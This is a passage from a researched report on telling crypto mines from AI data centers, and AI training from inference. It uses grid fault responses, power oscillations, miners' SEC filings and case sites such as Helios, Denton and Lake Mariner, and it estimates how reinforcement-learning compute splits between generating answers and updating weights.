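| October 29 | Load I | One | 0.628 | 34 | 22% |

The grid delivers power in three phases, each on its own wire, and most of the short circuits in the list affected only one. If a mine divides its machines evenly among the phases, a voltage dip on one phase should remove about a third of the load, though some transformer designs soften the dip before it reaches the machines. In the table, Loads A and B lost far more load when all three phases dipped, even though the voltage was almost the same. In central Texas, groups of mines lost between 17 and 67 percent of their load, and the two largest losses came from faults on all three phases.

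Loads G and I had the same voltage on October 29, but Load G lost all of its load while Load I kept more than three-quarters. Gravois suspects that sites like G have protection that disconnects the whole facility when its phases become unbalanced. *NERC Releases Incident Reports Highlighting Lessons Learned* (Davies, 2026) reports that NERC later found this kind of protection at mines, where some relays responded to the imbalance as if it were a fault and tripped the entire site. At other mines, the drives that run cooling equipment were set to stop at 0.96 per unit, so even a shallow voltage dip could shut everything down.

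A NERC review published in January 2026 covers 26 events in which crypto mines lost 17 to 95 percent of their load. The machines typically disconnected when the voltage fell to about 0.7 per unit (summarized in Wharton 2026, *NERC Lessons Learned / Incident Reviews*).

According to Davies, a mine recovers in stages. The power supplies stabilize, each machine starts its operating system and mining software, the software finds the boards that hold the mining chips, and the cooling returns to normal. This can take a few minutes or much longer, depending on the equipment and whether staff have to reset anything. The mine's load therefore climbs gradually, whereas a battery UPS can return a site's load to the grid within seconds.

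A sudden loss of load doesn't prove a site has computers. Owens, who runs an energy data platform, notes that one industrial plant on the Texas coast repeatedly dropped 400 to 700 MW between 2020 and 2023. ERCOT has traced some later events to industrial motor drives. In December 2022, a long period of low voltage in west Texas cut about 1,560 MW of load. Only 162 MW of that came from ten large electronic loads, while about 420 MW came from 24 oil and gas sites.

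### Judging a site by its loss and recovery

An observer with a fast meter at the site's own connection could use these differences as follows.

| What the meter records after a dip | Likely cause | Consistent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the load leaves and returns within seconds or minutes | Battery UPS | Cloud, or AI with backup power |
| Load stays off the grid for hours | Dip-counting scheme or rotary UPS, with generators | Cloud, or AI with backup power |
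| Part of the load leaves, mostly on one phase, and returns over several minutes | Machines without a UPS | Bitcoin mine, or AI without backup power |
| All of the load leaves, then climbs back over several minutes | Site-wide relay or cooling controls | Bitcoin mine, or AI without backup power |
| The load barely changes | Tolerant equipment, or a shallow dip | Any |

Recovery time alone is not enough to identify a site's use, because most of Dominion's load returned in 1 to 15 minutes after the later events, which overlaps with a mine's recovery time. Imbalance between the phases is more specific. A recorder at one west Texas mine, Load L, showed balanced power before a fault in November 2024 and unbalanced power afterwards, with most of the loss on the phase that dipped. A large UPS draws on all three phases, and Schneider Electric's older units move their entire load to batteries if any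 phase falls too far. A lasting imbalance therefore suggests that the machines have no central UPS. But small rack-level batteries might produce a similar imbalance if each draws on a single phase.

An AI hall without a UPS, such as Microsoft's GPU halls near Atlanta, is harder to tell from a mine because its servers also take several minutes to restart if they trip. A training run might recover in a distinctive way, because its GPUs can't resume work until enough of them are ready. Power would stay near the idle level and then rise sharply, while mining machines would come back one by one. This prediction comes from how training works, and the Virginia and Texas records don't test it.

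These records also don't show whether an analyst can identify an unknown site, because the utilities already knew which customers were mines and which were data centers. Geography explains part of the contrast, since ERCOT searched areas where mines were concentrated and the Virginia faults happened in an area crowded with data centers. PJM and NERC did not say how much of the Virginia load was AI.

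Grid disturbances reveal almost nothing about whether an AI site trains models or serves them. A server's power supply fails for the same reason in both cases, and a UPS switches to batteries whatever the servers are running. The only connection is that training centers are more likely to lack batteries, so a hall of accelerators that trips offline as a crypto mine would is slightly more likely to be used for training.

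A site's response to faults is more useful as evidence when it changes. If a mine lost about a third of its load in several single-phase faults, and later lost all of its load and regained it within 15 seconds, its owner has probably installed a UPS. Few miners would pay for one, so the change would be good evidence of conversion to AI or cloud computing. According to Davies, NERC also expects that behavior during faults may change as mines convert.

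New rules will weaken these clues in Texas. Ride-through requirements for large computing sites took effect there on August 1, 2026, according to Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (Gravois, 2026) describes a version from before their approval. It would require a site to return to 90 percent of its earlier load within two seconds of the voltage recovering, and would ban schemes that disconnect a site based only on a count of voltage dips.

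A mining machine that needs five minutes to restart would break the two-second rule. Crofford suggests keeping the control board powered during the dip, so the machine can return to full power in under a second. If manufacturers adopt this, new mines and new data centers could recover equally fast. The proposed rules exempted sites already operating, so a slow recovery would mostly identify older sites.

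### Oscillations that come from the computers

Training should be easier to recognize from a repeating swing in power than from a response to a fault. The best documented case is the 0.40 Hz cycle in Dominion's records, from a data center rated at 100 MW. In July 2025, power on a nearby transmission line began swinging by 10 to 15 MW and set off overload alarms. Engineers suspected that the grid had become unstable because another line had just gone out of service.

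In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) measured the frequencies present in the swings and compared how strongly each line and customer took part. The timing of changes in voltage and power then showed that the data center was the source. A full day of records showed that it had been cycling before the line went out of service. The outage had only forced more of the cycling power through the one remaining line.

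A year of data showed that the cycle changed.

| Period | Main frequency | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June to early September 2024 | 0.7 Hz | About 1.4 seconds |
| Most common pattern over the year | 0.2 Hz | 5 seconds |
| Appeared nearly a year after the site opened | 0.4 Hz | 2.5 seconds |

Each pattern lasted at least several days. Mishra and colleagues don't identify what the machines were running, but a swing of 10 to 15 percent of the site's rating means many of them were changing power together. That rules out ordinary inference on thousands of independent servers, and a mine's operator has no reason to pause all its machines at once. Training is the most likely explanation, and a series of large jobs with different step times would produce patterns like these. A scientific simulation or regular batches of inference could also produce them.

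The site's most common cycle, at 0.2 Hz, is too slow for Kimpson and colleagues' method to detect, but the method might pick up a weaker harmonic at 0.4 or 0.6 Hz.

Fast oscillations are better evidence about a site's power equipment than about the computing it does. In 2024, operators in Texas recorded a 23 Hz oscillation near a large electronic load. Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2026) report in *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* that it appeared when the load reached about 320 MW and faded as the load decreased. Oscillations from AI training would normally grow with the number of chips at work, without such a threshold, and are usually far slower.

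The 14.7 Hz oscillation that Dominion traced to a data center's UPS units also depended on grid conditions. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) found that it began after four generators at a nearby hydroelectric plant shut down, and ended shortly after operators adjusted a voltage-control device. Voltage records from the area also contained peaks at 1 Hz and its multiples, both before and during the oscillation, probably because of periodic voltage sags that the researchers describe as a separate disturbance. A 1 Hz pattern in the voltage near a data center is therefore weaker evidence of training than the same pattern in the site's own power draw.

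A site's power cycle may also change while the site does the same kind of work. Zhang and Rose (2026) warn in *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* that a large load's power variations can change with its software. Adding dummy work during pauses, as Meta did, is one such software change.

### Who has the records

Even utilities often lack measurements of individual data centers. Dominion has recorders throughout its transmission network, but they measure substations and lines that may supply several data centers. By February 2026, it had installed detailed meters at the connections of 51 data centers. It told the NERC conference that without such data, it could not determine how an individual facility had behaved. A data center can also switch between supply lines, so Dominion now requires a monitor on every line that could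 serve a large new customer.

In slow data, a response to a fault can look like a deliberate cut. After a fault in Texas on June 30, 2026, ERCOT instructed several power plants to reduce their output. Moore and Valles (2026), in *Recent Generator Ride-Through Events*, say that routine control-room data made it difficult to tell which plants had reacted to the fault and which to the instruction. Similarly, if a crypto mine switched off because of a high electricity price just after a voltage dip, it would be difficult to tell whether the price or the dip was the cause.

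Phasor measurement units, the fast grid sensors that could supply data for detecting training, work well for slow oscillations but have trouble representing faster ones, according to PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026). Dominion had stored only 30 readings a second, too few to distinguish an oscillation at 14.7 Hz from one at 15.3 Hz. Its engineers could tell which frequency it was only because a fault recorder had saved six minutes of the full waveform.

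The public can detect a large disturbance because the frequency changes across the whole grid. Owens reports that the company Ting recorded the July 2026 disturbance with its own sensors. The frequency change indicates roughly how much load disconnected, but not which sites. ERCOT's lettered tables give each mine's region and approved size. An outsider could compare these with company announcements, but the tables don't confirm a match. A participant in a webinar run by NASPI, a group that promotes fast grid measurement, said that data center waveforms are "very hard to come by" and that very few from real facilities are public.

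NERC's May 2026 alert should increase the number of recordings, but not public access to them. It asks transmission owners to record continuously at low resolution and capture disturbances at high resolution. They are also asked to share the data with grid planners and regulators who need it. The alert asks planners to treat converting a crypto mine into an AI training site as a change that calls for new studies. Although the advice is voluntary, grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report their progress by August 3. NERC then passes anonymized results to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

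In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file its first enforceable standards for computing sites by December 31. According to PJM, these standards won't include ride-through requirements, which are expected in 2027.

Inspectors on site have much less need of a disturbance, because they can look for batteries and generators directly and ask to see the protection settings. If a dip does happen, meters on both sides of the UPS would show whether the computers kept running after the site disconnected from the grid.

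## What do miners' company filings reveal about converted and mixed sites?

Bitcoin miners whose shares trade in the United States must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every year (Form 10-K), after each of the other three quarters (Form 10-Q) and after certain events (Form 8-K). Many miners are now converting their sites to AI, and their filings often give the power, tenants and revenue involved while the conversion is under way.

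### Why miners convert

AI tenants pay far more per megawatt than bitcoin mining earns. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner, signed a 20-year lease in July 2026 for 175 MW of IT load at its campus in Sandersville, Georgia. The lease should bring in about $6.6 billion, according to Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement*, an announcement by the law firm that advised the miner. That is about $215 for every MWh the computers would use if they ran at full load for 20 years. The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (2026) describes it as a triple-net lease, meaning the tenant also pays for electricity, maintenance and taxes. A mine full of S21 XP machines earned about $59 per MWh at the hashprice of early December 2026, and had to buy its electricity out of that.

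CleanSpark has to build the data center first. At Epoch AI's rough figure of $12 million per megawatt, that would cost about $2.1 billion, equal to a third of the rent.

Tenants pay partly for the grid connection, which has become scarce. Core Scientific's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter gives the prices of two sites it bought or agreed to buy in May. One, 260 acres in Hunt County, Texas, cost about $232.5 million and has an electricity agreement for a project of about 430 MW. The other, 40 acres in Muskogee, Oklahoma, will cost about $421 million and has agreements for up to 440 MW. The Oklahoma price is over $10 million an acre, about five times what McKinsey reports for data center land in northern Virginia, so Core Scientific was evidently paying for the power.

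Galaxy Digital, a crypto finance company that owns the Helios site in Texas, expects nearly half of the US data centers planned for 2026 to be late or cancelled because of power constraints and equipment shortages. Galaxy benefits if people believe this, because it already has a grid connection to offer.

### What carries over and what doesn't

A converted site keeps its land, substation and power contract, but most of the rest needs replacing because mining halls lack the cooling and backup power that AI tenants want. Core Scientific's *Form 10-K* for 2025 gives lead times of 12 to 18 months or longer for high-voltage transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems, and an existing substation provides only some of that equipment.

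Core Scientific demolished so much mining property during its conversions that it made accounting errors and had to restate its accounts for 2024 and the first three quarters of 2025. Galaxy bought the Helios mine in December 2022 for about $65 million and later arranged $1.4 billion of financing to convert it, according to the crypto newsletter Bankless.

Mining often continues while a site is being converted. Core Scientific plans to convert its whole portfolio within three years, and says it will mine at sites under conversion only to meet existing power commitments or a few contracts with other miners. Utilities increasingly require large customers to pay a minimum each month or use a minimum share of their reserved power. A miner that switched everything off during construction could have to pay for electricity it didn't use, or lose its claim to the supply.

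This makes a mine under conversion behave oddly. In the first quarter of 2026, Core Scientific's own mining machines earned $30.1 million and used $27.3 million of electricity. After depreciation, staff and other costs, the business lost $17.1 million. Minimum payments also make a converting mine's response to power prices a weaker clue, as they would under the Texas proposal.

### What the power figures mean

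A miner's announcement may give several figures in megawatts for the same sites. Core Scientific defines its terms in the 10-Q but warns that other operators may define similar terms differently.

| Term | Meaning | December 31, 2025 | March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross utility power | Supply that utilities have agreed to provide, including for future use | 1,426 MW | 1,860 MW |
| Leasable power | Estimated IT load that the sites could support for customers | 920 MW | 1,275 MW |
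| Leased power | IT load in signed contracts, whether or not service has begun | 590 MW | 590 MW |
| Billable power | Leased IT load for which customers are already paying | 120 MW | 225 MW |

In March 2026, then, a company with 1.9 GW of gross power had AI tenants paying for 12 percent of that figure.

Gross power is typically about 1.5 times the IT load. Galaxy has 800 MW of approved gross power at Helios, which supports 526 MW of "critical IT load", the power available to a tenant's computers. The ratio is higher than the peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes, perhaps because companies hold some supply in reserve. An analyst who mistook Helios's 800 MW for IT load would overestimate the computing capacity there by about half.

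The annual report is the best place to find individual sites. Core Scientific's 10-K lists the gross power at each location and the utility that supplies it, such as 394 MW from Denton Municipal Electric in Texas and 195 MW from Dalton Utilities in Georgia. These figures are the most the substations may deliver, so a grid operator can compare them directly with meter readings.

Event filings can show which sites a company has committed to AI. In April 2026, Core Scientific (2026) announced a plan to borrow $3.3 billion, with guarantees from subsidiaries named after Austin, Denton, Dalton, Marble and Muskogee. According to the 10-Q, the company was transferring the assets needed to develop specified data centers to these subsidiaries and their parent. The list of guarantors omits Calvert City, Grand Forks, Pecos and Auburn, which also appear in the 10-K. Those four sites were therefore more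 likely to still be mining, although a site can convert without being part of a particular loan.

### Counting machines and reading the accounts

Core Scientific reported 171,100 mining machines in operation at the end of 2024 and 151,400 a year later. It removed 28,500 of its own machines but ran 8,800 more for other miners, so its "self-mining" figures alone overstate how much mining stopped.

Miners usually also report their total computing speed in exahashes per second (EH/s, or 10¹⁸ guesses a second). Multiplying this by the machines' efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH) gives their power draw in megawatts. Core Scientific's sites had 17.9 EH/s at the end of 2025, including other miners' machines. If those machines averaged 20 to 30 J/TH, mining would draw 360 to 540 MW, compared with the 120 MW that AI tenants were paying for.

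Revenue gives a different impression. Core Scientific calls its AI business "colocation", meaning that it rents space, power and cooling to customers who install their own computers. The table shows its three businesses in the first quarter of 2026.

| Business | Revenue | Share of revenue | Electricity cost | Share of electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation for AI | $77.5 million | 67% | $21.1 million | 41% |
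| Its own mining | $30.1 million | 26% | $27.3 million | 53% |
| Hosting other miners | $7.6 million | 7% | $3.3 million | 6% |

If all three paid the same price for power, mining used 59 percent of the electricity in a quarter when AI brought in two-thirds of the revenue. The true split could differ because prices vary between sites.

The electricity cost is also the best evidence in the accounts that the tenants' computers are running. Long data center leases often require the tenant to pay whether or not it uses the space, so a landlord can collect rent on an empty hall. But Core Scientific charges its tenants for electricity at cost. At $50 per MWh, $21.1 million would buy an average of 195 MW over the quarter. Billable IT load rose from 120 to 225 MW in the same three months, so the tenants were probably using most of what they rented. The price is a guess, and halls that had power but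 weren't yet billable may account for some of the electricity.

### Leases, options and letters of intent

A letter of intent records that two companies want to negotiate a lease. It may bind them to secrecy, or to negotiate only with each other for a time, but it doesn't normally commit anyone to rent. A US public company generally has to file an 8-K within four business days of signing a material, enforceable contract, so a lease of hundreds of megawatts usually leads to one. A company may announce a letter of intent only in a press release.

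Companies often announce contracted and potential capacity together. In July 2026, Core Scientific (2026) described a partnership with the chipmaker AMD that could eventually cover 2.5 GW, but the signed agreements covered about 530 MW at five sites. The company added only the signed capacity to its total for leased power, which rose from 590 MW to about 1.1 GW.

CleanSpark's Sandersville tenant also obtained exclusivity over the miner's 885 MW of sites in Texas. That restricts CleanSpark's dealings with other customers, but The Block reports a lease only for the 175 MW in Georgia. MARA, another large miner, expected to sign two data center leases, but its managers have admitted that these could slip into 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026). Neither lease is evidence of a conversion until MARA signs it.

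Even a signed lease doesn't show what is running today. CleanSpark, for example, will start handing over the Sandersville halls in the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Rent payments are better evidence, and so are conditions set by a third party. Google agreed to back the lease payments of Fluidstack, an AI cloud company that rents space at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus. TeraWulf (2026) reports that it met the conditions for $600 million of this support by finishing a building called CB-3 in early July. Google had a financial reason to make sure the building was ready.

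### Helios, a conversion on schedule

Helios now has a single AI tenant, CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers. In July 2026, Galaxy Digital announced in *Galaxy Completes Phase I Of Its Helios Data Center Campus* that it had delivered about 200 MW of gross power, or 133 MW of IT load. Rent had started in the second quarter.

CoreWeave has committed to all 800 MW of approved supply under 15-year leases, according to Galaxy Digital. The next phase, with 260 MW of IT load, should start arriving in the first half of 2027. Until then, a meter at the Helios substation should show roughly a quarter of the supply Galaxy has leased out. Galaxy expects about $80 million of lease revenue per quarter from the first phase, according to The Block's *Galaxy shares sink 12% after Q2 loss*, so a sharp fall in that revenue would be a sign of trouble at the site.

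Public records outside the SEC's system can add details. In November 2026 a Galaxy subsidiary registered another building, Helios 5, with 349,594 square feet, a cost of $1.3 billion and a completion date of June 2028, according to Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026). An analyst can look for a building of that size in satellite images.

### Denton, a conversion that ran late

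Core Scientific started converting its mine at Denton, Texas, in November 2024, and the first 8 MW of AI computing was running by the end of May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q3 2025 earnings summary* records a plan to have 250 MW billable across all the company's sites by the end of 2025, but the company fell behind, and the 10-Q shows that it had 120 MW.

Core Scientific's announcements made the delay hard to see. In its fourth-quarter results, it highlighted about 350 MW of "energized" power, meaning capacity in halls that had electricity, and said it was on track to deliver 590 MW by early 2027. On the investor call, managers said customers were paying for nearly 200 MW and promised to report billing figures in future, according to Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350 MW Capacity, Sees 200 MW Billing*. At Denton, the company had delivered 67 MW of a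 planned 262 MW by the fourth quarter.

The tenant, CoreWeave, provided another hint in November 2025, when its chief executive blamed delays on an outside developer that was behind schedule (Fortune, 2025). CoreWeave didn't name the developer, and it rents from several. CoreWeave's customer agreed to later deliveries and a later end date, which preserved the contract's full value, so the delay would not have shown up in that total.

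The conversion has since caught up considerably. Epoch AI lists 262 MW of IT load now running at Denton. Across all its sites, Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). By then colocation brought in 92 percent of its revenue, and the company planned to stop mining entirely by the end of the year, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*.

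### Dowagiac, where the neighbors noticed

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's account independently. Hyperscale Data, a small company that owns a data center in Dowagiac, Michigan, announced that it had stopped mining bitcoin there on September 1, 2026, and would turn the site over to AI. In ABC57's *Bitcoin mining ceases at Dowagiac data center, consistent humming no longer heard*, people living nearby said the constant hum had gone. This is good evidence that the mining machines' fans had stopped, but it doesn't show that AI computers had replaced them.

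The site also shows that power per square foot can be a misleading clue. Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center* describes a 1972 factory with 617,000 square feet of floor and 30 MW of power. That is about 49 W per square foot, less than at an average Virginia data center, even though the site had hosted both mining and high-performance computing. The density was low because the equipment didn't fill the large old building.

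The company wants to expand to 340 MW, including 40 MW from on-site gas generators. A meter at the utility's substation would not measure the power from those generators.

### Two uses behind one substation

Lake Mariner still mixes mining with AI, although TeraWulf has added AI halls in steps since September 2025 and has converted parts of the mine. Apart from the 22.5 MW already mentioned, the table's late-2025 figures come from Blockspace's *TeraWulf 2025 earnings*, and the 2026 figures come from TeraWulf's own results.

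| Quarter | AI IT load at the end | AI lease revenue | Other revenue, mostly mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 22.5 MW | $7.2 million | $43.4 million |
| Fourth, 2025 | 39 MW | $9.7 million | $26.1 million |
| Second, 2026 | 81 MW | $31.9 million | $12.9 million |

Suppose a utility's meter showed that the campus's power use averaged 200 MW in the second quarter of 2026. The filings can show how that hypothetical load might be split.

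The AI halls had at most 81 MW of IT load. With a peak PUE of 1.4, they could have drawn no more than about 113 MW, so mining used at least 87 MW. The AI load could still have been zero, because tenants may rent halls before they fill them.

Mining revenue gives the other limit. The quarter's $12.9 million, spread over 2,184 hours, is about $5,900 an hour. A 20 J/TH machine earns $54 to $83 per MWh at hashprices between $25.93 and $40. If the quarter's average hashprice was in that range, the mine ran at an average of 71 to 109 MW and AI used the rest.

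| Evidence | AI | Mining |
|---|---|---|
| Meter alone | 0–200 MW | 0–200 MW |
| Meter and AI capacity | 0–113 MW | 87–200 MW |
| Meter, AI capacity and mining revenue | 91–113 MW | 87–109 MW |

An analyst could narrow the range further with the actual daily hashprice and the fleet's reported efficiency. The result would still be a quarterly average, and the mine may have switched off on some afternoons and run at well over 109 MW at other times.

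This calculation also shows why revenue is a poor guide to a site's main use. AI brought in 71 percent of TeraWulf's revenue that quarter but used only about half of the power in the example.

A grid operator can tell mining from AI more directly by watching how the campus responds to power prices. If its load drops from 200 to 100 MW during an hour when prices are above the mining break-even point, the remaining 100 MW is probably AI. This method fails if the mine has a reason to keep running, so the filings are a useful check on it. An inspector could avoid the problem by metering each building separately.

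Construction adds a third kind of load, because a new hall can draw many megawatts for a few weeks without mining or running AI. Engineers commonly test new halls with electric heaters that stand in for computers. TeraWulf has another 336 MW of IT load under construction in two buildings, and the first hall had begun commissioning by the time the company reported its second-quarter results, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf’s AI Leasing Revenue Reaches 71% as Data Center Shift Accelerates*.

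### Using filings to test other clues

Testing how well satellite images or meter readings identify a site's use requires sites whose use is already known. Company filings are among the best public sources of this information because they often name the location, and investors can sue a company over false statements in them.

However, the legal protection is strongest for past results in annual and quarterly reports, which the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify. US law shields companies from much of the liability for forecasts, including most delivery dates, if they come with suitable warnings. Companies also normally "furnish" their earnings releases to the SEC instead of filing them, which exempts the releases from one of the stricter liability rules but not from the general ban on fraud. Core Scientific reported its 350 MW of energized power in an earnings release.

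Certified figures can also be wrong. Core Scientific restated its accounts and disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls, meaning a flaw that could let a significant error through. The error concerned the value of demolished property, so it casts little doubt on which sites had converted.

Delay is a bigger problem for labels. When the 10-K for 2025 came out on March 2, 2026, customers were paying for nearly 200 MW, up from 120 MW on the date the report covers. A researcher should leave out images and meter readings from the months when a site was changing, or label that period as mixed.

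Filings also cover an unrepresentative group of sites. Private companies generally don't have to publish them, and the sites described here are former mines. A method that identified AI halls perfectly at Helios and Denton might only be detecting old mines with new cooling equipment, so it would need a separate test on sites built for AI.

Filings are least useful for telling training from inference. Core Scientific describes its tenants' work only as AI and high-performance computing. The tenant at Sandersville plans "a range of computing workloads", according to Webull's *CleanSpark Stock Jumps After Inking $6.6 Billion, 20-Year Data Center Lease*. The landlord may not know any more than that, because the company that signs the lease is often not the one that uses the chips. CoreWeave has transferred its contracts for one building at Dalton and one at Denton to a subsidiary, which relies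 on payments from an unnamed customer. Epoch AI lists OpenAI only as the "likely" user at Denton. Galaxy has said that the chips in the first phase at Helios will go to a public company worth several trillion dollars, but has not named it.

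## Is training or inference a lasting property of a site?

An AI data center could switch between training and inference from one month to the next, though analysts still label these facilities "training sites" or "inference sites" as if their use were permanent. Some equipment ties a site to one use for years, but most doesn't, and some work at AI laboratories is both training and inference. Company filings seldom reveal whether a tenant trains models or serves them.

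### Why a site might keep one use

Grid researchers tend to describe training and inference as happening in different buildings. Huang and colleagues call single-purpose sites common. Ko and Zhu describe large central GPU clusters for training and fine-tuning, with inference in lower-power zones or small local sites. Mughees and colleagues consider the power needs of training and inference comparable and see a sharper difference in timing. Operators schedule training jobs and can foresee their pauses, but inference depends on when users send requests, most of which can't wait.

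These differences affect what a company buys. Microsoft's network near Atlanta can connect GPUs across the whole site, which would waste money at a site that only answers requests. But the money already spent on it is no reason to keep the site on training, because the same GPUs can serve users just as well.

A hall with a slow network can't take part in large training runs by ordinary methods until the owner rewires it. The network therefore restricts a cheaply wired inference site to its current use more than it restricts a training site.

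Chips made only for inference, such as those in Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, limit a site even more. They keep the model's parameters in small, fast memory on the chip. Training needs far more memory because it has to store intermediate results until the backward pass uses them. A hall with only these racks would be poorly suited to training a large model, but a hall that also had GPU racks could train on the GPUs.

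### Why the same site changes use

The accelerators in most AI halls can do both training and inference. OpenAI has trained and served models at Abilene, and DeepSeek switched servers from serving users to research at night. Anthropic has built software that helps decide which work runs on which chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that this software covers Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, spread over several cloud providers. What a building is used for may therefore depend on its tenant's software settings, which the landlord doesn't control.

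Clusters also tend to move toward inference as they age. Each step of a training run can only finish when the slowest chip does, so developers prefer large groups of their newest chips for the biggest runs. An older cluster may still answer requests well when it is too small or too slow to train the next big model.

Colossus 1, which went from training Grok to serving Claude subscribers, is the best documented example of this move. The age of its chips may not be the reason, because Futurum Group reports in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic's agreement also covers GPUs at the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX, which owns the GPUs, has changed its business model to rent out some of its capacity, including to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Commercial demand explains the rentals at both sites better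 than chip age does.

Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing through 2029, according to Forlini. A contract that long determines who uses the chips, but not necessarily what the chips run. If Anthropic decided to train a model at Colossus 1 next spring, the buildings and cooling plant would look the same as they do now.

Demand can also change how a whole company uses its computing. OpenAI had about 0.6 GW of computing at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later. Epoch AI estimates that research and development (R&D), which includes training, took the larger share in 2024, and that R&D and inference were about equal in 2025. If inference's share of power in 2024 matched its share of spending, about a quarter, then its power rose about sixfold, from roughly 0.16 GW to 0.95 GW, while R&D's power doubled. These figures don't show that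 any site switched from training to inference, because OpenAI could have put all the extra inference in new buildings.

Training can also stop suddenly for reasons unrelated to the hardware. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a type of training, while it strengthened safeguards, according to The Rundown AI. Someone measuring a site during the pause could have reached a different conclusion about its use than someone measuring it a month earlier.

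### Work that is both

Large language models go through two main stages of training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant.

Pretraining fits the usual picture of training, because the chips spend nearly all their time processing existing data and adjusting parameters. In a typical reinforcement-learning run, they repeat a longer cycle:

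1. The model generates many answers to a set of problems.
2. A program or another model scores the answers.
3. The chips adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The servers that generate answers load the new parameters and start again.

The first step is inference, the same work the chips do when they answer a customer. The second step is also inference if another model does the scoring. Only the third step changes the model.

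Several other kinds of work also use inference without serving a customer.

| Work | What the chips mostly do | Who or what it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | Generate text | Users |
| Pretraining | Adjust parameters | The next model |
| Reinforcement learning | Generate text, then adjust parameters | The next model |
| Synthetic data | Generate text or images | The next model |
| Evaluation | Generate text | Researchers who compare models |
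| Monitoring | Read and judge another model's output | Safety staff |

A site can be classified by the computation it runs or by the purpose of that computation. Only the computation matters when interpreting power measurements. Under an agreement meant to slow the development of new models, the purpose might matter more, because a site that spends a year producing synthetic data could contribute a great deal to the next model without ever adjusting a parameter.

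The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot with the type of work. At that rate, monitoring inference on 10,000 GPUs would take about 2,000 more GPUs.

A company can divide reinforcement learning between sites. One site could generate answers and send them to another, which adjusts the model's parameters and sends them back. For a model with 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, the updated parameters would total 2 terabytes and take about 160 seconds to send over a 100 Gb/s link. The first site would run only inference, although all of its output would be used for training.

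### How a reinforcement-learning run divides its computing

Developers rarely publish how much of a reinforcement-learning run goes into generating answers, but it can be estimated from chip utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that is used. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining. They assume 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning because much of it is inference, which has lower utilization. The midpoints are 25 and 12.5 percent.

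Let one unit be the arithmetic needed to generate one token. Adjusting the parameters on that token takes about three units, two of them for the backward pass. The whole cycle then takes four units per token. Chip time is arithmetic divided by utilization:

- whole cycle: 4 ÷ 0.125 = 32
- adjusting parameters, at the utilization of pretraining: 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12
- generating answers: 32 − 12 = 20

The chips therefore spend 20 ÷ 32, or about 63 percent, of their time on inference, but three-quarters of the arithmetic goes into adjusting parameters. Whether the run is mostly inference or mostly training depends on whether it is measured by chip time or by operations. In a run with 10,000 GPUs and separate servers for the two jobs, about 6,250 would be generating answers and 3,750 adjusting parameters. Only the GPUs adjusting parameters would have to pause together at every training step.

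The split depends heavily on how the developer sets up the run.

| Variation | Share of chip time spent generating |
|---|---|
| Each answer used for one adjustment, as above | 63% |
| Each answer used for two adjustments | 45% |
| Half of the answers thrown away | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning at about 3 percent utilization | 90% |

The last row uses the middle of a lower range, 1 to 10 percent, that Denain and Wu used in their cost simulation, along with 23 percent for pretraining. All these utilization figures are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the time spent scoring answers. If a model does the scoring, inference takes up even more of the run.

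### How laboratories divide their computing

AI companies use most of their R&D computing for something other than the final run, which produces the model they release. They also run smaller experiments, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a final run as

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour,

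with a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They compared the results with what three companies spent on R&D computing.

| Company and period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public. Training's share of MiniMax's R&D spending is uncertain because about 40 percent of the estimated training cost comes from one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding that model's family lowers the share to about 12 percent, though this is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes the family's experiments.

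Z.ai doesn't fit the theory that companies behind the leaders need fewer experiments. It is much smaller than OpenAI, yet both spent about a tenth of their R&D computing on final training runs.

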